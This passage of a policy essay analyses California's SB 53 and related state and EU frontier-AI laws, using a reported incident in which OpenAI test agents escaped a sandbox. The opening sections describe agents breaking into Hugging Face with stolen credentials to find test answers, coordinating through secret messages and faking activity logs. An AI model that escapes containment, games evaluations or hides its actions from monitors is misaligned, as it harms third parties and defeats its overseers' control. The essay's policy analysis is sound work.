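OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved across OpenAI's internal network to a computer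 that could connect to the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal-only research model, which was responsible for much of the activity. Earlier, in May, agents had begun to use the package service to communicate with one another, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage.

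The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The investigation covered only 18 days, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

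Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI designed the test, removed the safeguards and ran the network. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The immediate damage was limited, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind the company has found from its models so far.

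### Whether the law required a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was almost certainly referring to the type of incident rather than to training compute, because the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

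Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the attack with each of the law's four categories. Three of them require actual harm, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth doesn't, but it has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
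- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour;
- the way it happened demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence of faked logs and secret messages came out in late August, after Snow had told legislators that no report was due. This evidence makes the first condition look much easier to meet.

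On the second condition, KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack targets inside a sandbox, not whether they would escape and deceive it.

Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy. Hundreds of agents working together to break out and attack a real company is alarming, but the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The more serious problem is that the developer is the first to judge whether an incident demonstrates a higher risk, and it has most of the relevant information and an obvious reason to decide that no report is due. As Arnold and Llerena point out, regulators need reports to find out how serious an incident was, so it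 makes little sense to require proof of seriousness first.

The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle. Public evidence doesn't show whether either model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had enough chips to train such a model, but its published results don't give compute figures. The statute refers to "one or more" frontier models, so only one of the two needed to be above the threshold. If both were below it, OpenAI had no duty to report, regardless of how the agents behaved or what harm they did.

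A report was therefore due only if at least one model was above the compute threshold and the incident also met the definition. Changing only one of these conditions might not have made the attack reportable. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill had more ways to trigger state involvement, but its final version also required more than 10^26 FLOP, so it would not have solved the compute problem. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois copied California's incident definition word for word, so their laws will have the same weakness when they take effect.

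The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report, which Arnold and Llerena note need contain hardly more than a date and a short summary. The state also doesn't have to tell the public.

Most of what the public knows came from companies that chose to publish it, outside researchers whom OpenAI let in, and journalists. Some evidence suggests that this left a lot out. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and depends on what counts as losing control, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure missed incidents that a broader duty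 to disclose would have revealed.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta's case relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which depends on how much compute a model took to train. General laws like these apply whether or not a model meets the frontier definition. However, they mostly operate after something has gone wrong, and a developer may learn only from a court what it should have done.

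### What California's November report recommends

Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026. The preamble to his order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), refers to AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who has long argued for a register of large models.

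The report's answer to narrow incident definitions is to make developers report any loss of control, even if it harmed nobody, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. CalMatters adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable under the broader reporting rule if the models were covered, and presumably so would many of the 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint.

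This would mean more work for developers that test their models thoroughly, because they will find more problems. To make that manageable, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first with details later, periodic reports for less urgent events, and the option to combine and anonymise reports. They also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, because otherwise a company could avoid having to report problems by not looking for them.

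The recommendations on scope are less clear. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. Taken literally, only the governor's version would cover a start-up with a small model. CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes no change to the 10^26 threshold. If legislators widened the incident definition but kept the current definition of a frontier model, the 9 × 10^25 model in the earlier example would still be exempt.

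Two of the proposals avoid this problem because they concern a company's total compute, regardless of whether any one model is above 10^26. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their compute among uses, and the state could limit the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Companies would then have an incentive to game the definition of "AI research", and Wiblin warns that they could relabel their work to stay outside it.

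These are recommendations to California's legislature, which returns on 7 December 2026. Wiblin says a law it passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. The legislature could act faster with a two-thirds majority or in a special session. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

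### The case for compute as a first filter

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he criticised the bill for focusing on only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. A threshold can be a poor measure of danger and still be a sensible way to decide whom to regulate, so the two decisions are less inconsistent than they look.

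Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this argument most fully in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. Their reasons include practical ones that appeal to legislators. More capable models tend to need more training compute, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts, so duties can begin before anyone uses the model. Outsiders can check the figure, for example with the help of the company that rented out the chips. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies and most academics.

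Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, because it is a rough proxy for risk. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do.

Flagging many harmless models does little harm in a filter like this, because a closer look will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody looks at it again. The argument therefore supports a fairly low threshold with light duties at first, and a way to add models the filter misses. The EU's law comes reasonably close, since its threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the European Commission can designate models below it. SB 53 has a threshold ten times as high and no procedure for adding a model, so someone could accept everything Heim and Koessler say and still think that California uses compute badly.

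*Beyond Training* collects the objections to compute thresholds. The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Others accept thresholds as a practical device but also want capability evaluations and monitoring after release. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are a useful pre-screen but can't replace rules for what happens after training. Heim and Koessler's position is close to this, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a law should rely on thresholds.

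Compute at the time of use is harder to use as a filter, because it depends on what each user asks for and nobody knows the total before release. *Beyond Training* therefore looks at measures that apply while people use a model, such as having cloud providers check who their customers are. Of the 20 measures it rates, 15 rely on technology that major providers already sell or use. But the ratings assume a cooperative provider, and none of the measures is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Customer checks would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own network.

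The review that led to SB 53 also favoured compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom convened after his veto, considered several kinds of threshold. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's summary, the report found that training compute may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. It raised more doubts about thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as the number of employees, because they might leave out important companies.

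### Companies, lower thresholds and capability tests

The scope of the law is still open to change. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the choices that California has to make early on. The main proposals would have different effects on the cases above:

| Change | Strong model below 10^26 FLOP from a large developer | Attack on Hugging Face | Strong model from a small developer | Who takes on new duties |
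|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover companies by what they spend on AI research | Covered | Models covered, incident definition still too narrow | Missed | Big spenders on AI that train no frontier models |
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers | Covered, unless it is below 10^25 too | Models very probably covered, incident definition still too narrow | Missed | Large companies whose best models are between 10^25 and 10^26 |
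| Use capability tests | Covered if it does well on the test | Probably too late | Covered if the developer has to test it | Everyone who has to run the tests |
| Require reports of any loss of control | Missed | Reportable if either model was above 10^26 | Missed | Developers that the law already covers |

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than individual models. They suggest that a company's annual spending on AI research and development could determine whether it is covered. Many of the risks are hard to assign to a single model because they come from how a company operates, including how it secures its systems and uses its unreleased models. A spending test would also be less sensitive to changes in how developers train models. If a company moves its budget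 from training to inference, its models' training compute falls but its total spending doesn't.

The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well. The main model was an unreleased research system, the agents ran on OpenAI's own network, and the failures were in security and monitoring. Under a spending test, a regulator could decide whether OpenAI was covered without knowing how much compute had gone into that model.

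The doubts raised in the 2025 expert report about developer-level thresholds are convincing for headcount, since a small team can build a very strong model, and for revenue, since a well-funded start-up may have none. They are weaker for spending on AI research, because any developer training at the largest scale will spend a lot on it. A spending test would still miss a company that spent little because it used better algorithms or distilled someone else's model. It could also cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and never trains a general-purpose model.

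California could get much of the benefit without a new test. It could keep using 10^26 FLOP and revenue to decide which companies are covered, but apply the incident duty to all of a covered company's general-purpose models. No new companies would come under the law, and the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model would no longer be exempt from incident reporting. Legislators could leave the transparency report requirement as it is, so that developers don't have to publish a report for every minor model. This would not help with small developers, but it seems to be the least burdensome way to close the gap in the wording.

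Anthropic's proposal keeps the compute test but lowers the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had 23 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 and only two above 10^26, so the change would cover many more models. Most of the 23 came from companies that already had a larger model or were likely to train one soon. The burden would more clearly be new for Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco, which each had one model on the list, estimated well below 10^26, and have far more than $500 million in revenue. Small start-ups would not face the extra duties.

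This proposal is simple to write, and developers can tell in advance whether it covers them, but it would probably need revising before long. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets a little over three years of progress. Distilled models could fall below 10^25 sooner than that.

Capability tests address the underlying concern most directly, because they would cover a dangerous model regardless of who built it or how little compute it took. The US government now uses a classified test of this kind for hacking. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. This adds little cost for large developers, which run such tests anyway, but a small developer might have to pay for an expensive evaluation only to learn that it has no duties.

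The result also depends on how the tester runs the test. In the earlier example, a model with a 2% chance of breaking into a system in one attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A regulator would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, and whether the safeguards are on, and each of these choices could move a model across the threshold. OpenAI switched its safeguards off to see what the models could really do.

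The incident happened during that same test. If a developer's duties begin only once a model has shown it is good at hacking, those duties begin after the most dangerous part of the evaluation. Testing earlier versions during training would help, but a model can improve a lot between tests. A compute threshold or a company-level test would at least have applied before OpenAI started the evaluation, so it could have required a secure sandbox and proper monitoring from the beginning.

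## What developers did under the California, New York and Illinois laws

SB 53 mostly requires covered developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and be honest about them. It does not specify how to build a sandbox or when to stop a dangerous test. Any effect of the law should therefore appear first in what companies write, and then in how closely they follow it.

### Duties and penalties

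California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
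- send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework.

The attorney general enforces these duties, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, so bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

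Some of the duties require very little of companies that were already fairly transparent. Many developers publish a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a developer whose system cards already contain the required information has met the transparency duty.

New York's duties, largely copied from California's, begin on 1 January 2027, and repeat violations carry a maximum penalty of $3 million. In Illinois, the disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no other state requires independent safety audits of frontier models.

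*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but it disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that certified auditors and agreed standards did not yet exist. The NYU centre finds this objection weak because everyone has until 2028 to prepare. But extra time doesn't settle what auditors should measure a company against. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the auditors' job as assessing compliance, and if that mainly means compliance with the company's own framework, a developer that promised little will pass easily.

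Only California's duties bind anyone so far. Any effect of the other two laws in 2026 would have to come from companies preparing early.

### The first year's documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, the risk that a model sabotages its developer or escapes control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

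Anthropic described much of this as an evolution of practices it had followed for years, and noted that it already released detailed system cards. It had endorsed the bill, so it had some reason to present compliance as easy, but the description fits the record, since its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023. The law probably explains why this document exists and when it came out, but much less of the conduct described in it.

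According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but with little to enforce them. The timing is some of the better evidence that regulation affected publication across the industry. However, California's influence is hard to separate from the EU's because the same companies were preparing for both sets of rules.

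The index gave failing grades to three companies: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI has trained a model with about five times the compute set by California's threshold, while public estimates for DeepSeek and Mistral are well below it. So a developer far above the threshold can do as badly as developers below it. The law may still have had an effect, because xAI might have done even worse without it. Researchers can't estimate that effect from one year's grades, which don't show how each company's practices changed.

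Much less is public about what companies have sent to the state. ObjectSecurity, a security vendor, notes that California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports every year, starting in 2027. The most informative public fact for 2026 is that officials did not require a report on the attack on Hugging Face.

The confidential risk summaries are even harder to assess. A developer covered since January would have owed several by December on the default schedule, but outsiders can't read them, and it isn't obvious what a good one contains. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on this in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They propose that developers disclose a model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safety measures and who is responsible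 for it. Usage seems especially important, because a model that answers questions for 20 researchers poses a different risk from one that runs thousands of experiments with little supervision.

This secrecy matters more than it would for an ordinary safety law. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues at Carnegie explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy, with companies choosing their own safety practices and the government checking their claims. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. If officials learn a lot from the private summaries, the law could be serving its purpose without any visible change in conduct, but the public can't currently tell whether it is.

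In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect risk management or actual harm. More documents are now available to compare, but it still seems too early to assess the laws' effect on harm.

The definition has probably also created some work for companies that turn out to be exempt. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) recommends that companies developing or deploying frontier models first do a "threshold analysis" to find out whether the law applies to them.

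### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives an account of the framework's origin that needs correcting. It states that OpenAI released the framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 and expressly designed it to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

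OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that helps companies comply with the AI Act, but not New York or Illinois. The date the Illinois bill passed is also uncertain. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts it on 27 May, the day before OpenAI published the framework. Even if both happened on the same day, OpenAI can't have written a 20-page framework in response to that afternoon's vote.

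OpenAI did have the other states in mind. In July, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), described the three state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as movement towards a common baseline. New York and Illinois copied so much of California's law that a framework written for California will meet many of their requirements. The framework is therefore evidence of how OpenAI responded to California and EU law, but almost no evidence of how it responded to Illinois law.

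Parts of the document look like direct responses to legal texts, while others come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older voluntary policy:

| Part of the new framework | Apparent origin | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top cyber tier: a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Preparedness Framework, "Critical" level | Mostly the label |
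| Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53 | A much lower bar for what counts as severe |
| Loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them | SB 53 | New wording |
| OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days, and reviews the framework every 12 months | SB 53 | A promise that outsiders can partly check |
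| Harmful manipulation is a risk category | EU Code of Practice | A new category, which OpenAI calls exploratory |
| OpenAI considers every six months whether to update reports on its most capable models | EU Code of Practice | A new routine |

The wording about murder, assault, extortion and theft is probably the strongest evidence that SB 53 shaped the text. It follows the statute closely, and someone who started from the technical problem of controlling AI would be unlikely to list those four crimes.

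OpenAI lowered its bar for severe harm, but a model that was acceptable under the old policy would probably be acceptable under the new one. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, severe harm meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's conduct would have changed a lot if it had started to require strong safeguards whenever a model might contribute to 50 deaths, but the cyber tiers that guide its decisions describe nearly the same capabilities as before.

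It's harder to say whether the operational parts are new. OpenAI writes that it has an incident response plan covering automated monitoring, escalation by employees and reports to the authorities, but it doesn't say when it adopted the plan. The plan did not work well enough that summer. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This was less than two months after the framework came out.

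The legal definitions had a clearer effect on which models the framework covers. OpenAI says the new framework, which it wrote for regulators, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not. A very capable model trained with little compute could therefore fall under only the voluntary framework. The EU's lower threshold closes part of this gap. The new framework's risk assessment process also applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal ones, although the more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

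### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two safety policies. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks developers should do. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and uses a newer document for specific legal obligations.

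Without the law, a company would have little reason to keep some of its commitments separate from the document that the state can enforce. The motive may be innocent, since a company that can be penalised for breaking a published promise may want somewhere to set out ambitious or experimental ideas without making each one a legal duty. But the same arrangement lets a company keep its most demanding commitments out of the enforceable document.

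Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Tier 3 of the new framework describes almost the same cyber capability, but the new framework contains no such pledge. OpenAI promises in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also writes that a model with acceptable risk may be approved for continued development, which suggests that a model with unacceptable risk might not be, but this is much weaker than an explicit commitment to stop.

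Press coverage of the Preparedness Framework's legal status changed over the same period. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) treated the company's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, after the new framework came out, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI had not dropped the pledge to halt, but it had named a different document as its framework under SB 53, which probably made the pledge harder for California to enforce.

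SB 53 makes this kind of response fairly predictable, because it penalises broken promises and has much less to say about missing ones. The expected fine for including a promise is roughly

chance of breaking it × chance that the state proves it × penalty

If a company has a 10% chance of breaking the promise and the state has a 50% chance of proving it, the expected penalty is $50,000, assuming the maximum fine of $1 million. That seems too little to drive policy at a company of OpenAI's size. Lawyers may worry more about investigations, private lawsuits and bad press, or they may dislike binding commitments on principle. Either way, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without becoming any safer.

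### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification should also have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards and so broke the law by not following its own published rules.

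OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the system card. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxies.

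The Midas Project has the better argument about procedure. OpenAI could have clarified the rule before it had a model that might break it. Instead, it explained the rule in the same document that announced the release, which invited suspicion that it had chosen the reading that suited the product. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the original wording ambiguous.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. A court would need to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, because the framework duty applies to a developer's frontier models. It would then have to decide what the policy meant and whether the proxy tests were good enough. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

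The July attack weakened OpenAI's defence for its later models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly still argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

Several experts also thought that the July models had reached the Critical level. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the policy, but saw room for dispute because one route to that level requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the attack had involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. In both disputes, the company had written the rule, held most of the evidence and made the first decision on whether it applied.

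The complaint does show one effect of SB 53. Before 2026, a company accused of departing from its safety policy risked embarrassment, but from January it could also face a penalty, and OpenAI had to defend its compliance with a statute. The complaint may also have encouraged OpenAI to write a separate legal framework three months later, although that is a guess based on timing.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

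California Attorney General Bonta filed a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and none under SB 53. The caption of the complaint cites section 17200 and following of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code, both much older than any frontier AI law.

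International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The case doesn't depend on SB 53, but SB 53 might still come up in argument because a breach of another statute could in principle support a claim of unlawful practices.

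Part of the complaint, though, concerns conduct close to what SB 53 was written to address. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but failed to follow its internal policies. A claim that OpenAI had broken its SB 53 framework would have raised difficult questions about training compute and how far the framework applies to internal models. Consumer protection law avoids both questions because the state can challenge a misleading promise in any company document.

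The penalties are different too. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control in the complaint as one violation by each entity, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The court may count violations differently, for instance by treating misleading statements as separate violations. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Either could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

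The complaint also alleges that the state struggled to get information from OpenAI, which answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri mentions detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and continued work with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI changes its testing because of the suit, it will be responding to general consumer and nuisance law, not the frontier definition.

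### Did the law stop developers from weakening their commitments?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation about six weeks before SB 53 took effect, argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Enforcement in the first year mostly followed that pattern. A watchdog group found the alleged breach in February by comparing public documents, and the attorney general's case followed an attack that OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed.

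The group's broader charge is that leading developers weakened their commitments while no external standard stopped them. There is good evidence that they weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans evidently did little to constrain the companies.

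But this example is weak evidence about SB 53, because the law doesn't cover military use. SB 53 discourages developers from secretly weakening their commitments but does little to stop them from doing so openly. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Johnston described the standard as very low, because a developer must adopt a plan but can choose which one and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

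Anthropic made a modest case for SB 53, arguing that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition increased. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours mandated transparency as a starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state approaches that became law mirror existing industry practice. If so, we should expect SB 53 to produce few improvements and to prevent some backsliding, though prevention is hard to see in data.

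*Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. Researchers could test Anthropic's claim fairly directly by comparing how often these changes occur before and after January 2026. The comparison should treat legal frameworks and voluntary policies separately. If undisclosed changes became rarer in the legal frameworks but stayed common in the voluntary policies, that would be good evidence that the law had an effect and that splitting the documents had limited it.

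No outside standard set a minimum level of safety, and SB 53 has not supplied one. The law still made some difference, because it made published commitments enforceable. This allowed The Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

### The training pauses of 2026

The biggest visible changes in what developers did that year were decisions to stop or delay training, and the state laws don't seem to have caused any of them.

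In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyber capability, and the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The announcement came less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a broader pause, covering training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

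The definition that mattered in August was OpenAI's own. The August pause closely resembles what the company had pledged to do at the Critical level, and that pledge depends on what a model can do, not on compute or revenue. The pledge appears in OpenAI's voluntary policy but not in the framework it wrote for SB 53. The September pause followed a specific security failure. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to pause both times if its models had been on the other side of California's threshold.

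Legal pressure may still have contributed to the pauses. California legislators questioned officials about the attack on 10 August, and OpenAI could expect more scrutiny if something similar happened again. The attorney general's investigative subpoena came in October and the lawsuit in November, so neither can have prompted the pauses, although OpenAI may have expected legal action.

Legal agreements specific to OpenAI may also have contributed to the 2026 pauses. The company made them when it restructured, and they were intended to give its nonprofit independent oversight of the business, partly through a Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors the agreements, quotes committee member Zico Kolter as saying that requests for more information had delayed a model, without details of when or why. If the committee did play a part in the pauses, that would be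 a result of OpenAI's corporate history, and developers with equally large models wouldn't necessarily be under the same pressure.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. It said that its own new safeguards had been very expensive and had delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't absorb the expense, but also that they might be necessary. The current revenue test would shield small start-ups, so any harm to smaller competitors depends mostly on whether California later extends the duties to them.

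Last, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily delay a larger training run by six weeks, until January 2027. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so a developer that falls six weeks behind trains with about 17% less compute than it otherwise would at the same date. That is about as large as the effect the law might have on a developer near the threshold. In the notch model, a $5 million compliance cost would lead only developers already close to the threshold to cut their runs, and by at most 25%.

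No state law requires a developer to delay a training run of any size, and the timing makes it unlikely that a developer would have delayed one to avoid these laws. New York's duties and the first of Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027, so a company trying to avoid them would have had more reason to hurry than to wait. Hurrying would have helped little if California's law already covered the company.

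## What developers did under the European Union's AI Act

The EU's law should put more pressure on developers than the American state laws do. Its compute threshold is lower, and its maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Researchers can therefore compare what developers did in the year before the Commission could fine them with what they have done in the few months since.

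### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "most advanced" is not a fixed level, so the standard should rise as models improve. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission changes it through secondary legislation.

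The procedure for a new model works like this:

1. The developer estimates the model's total training compute before the main pretraining run.
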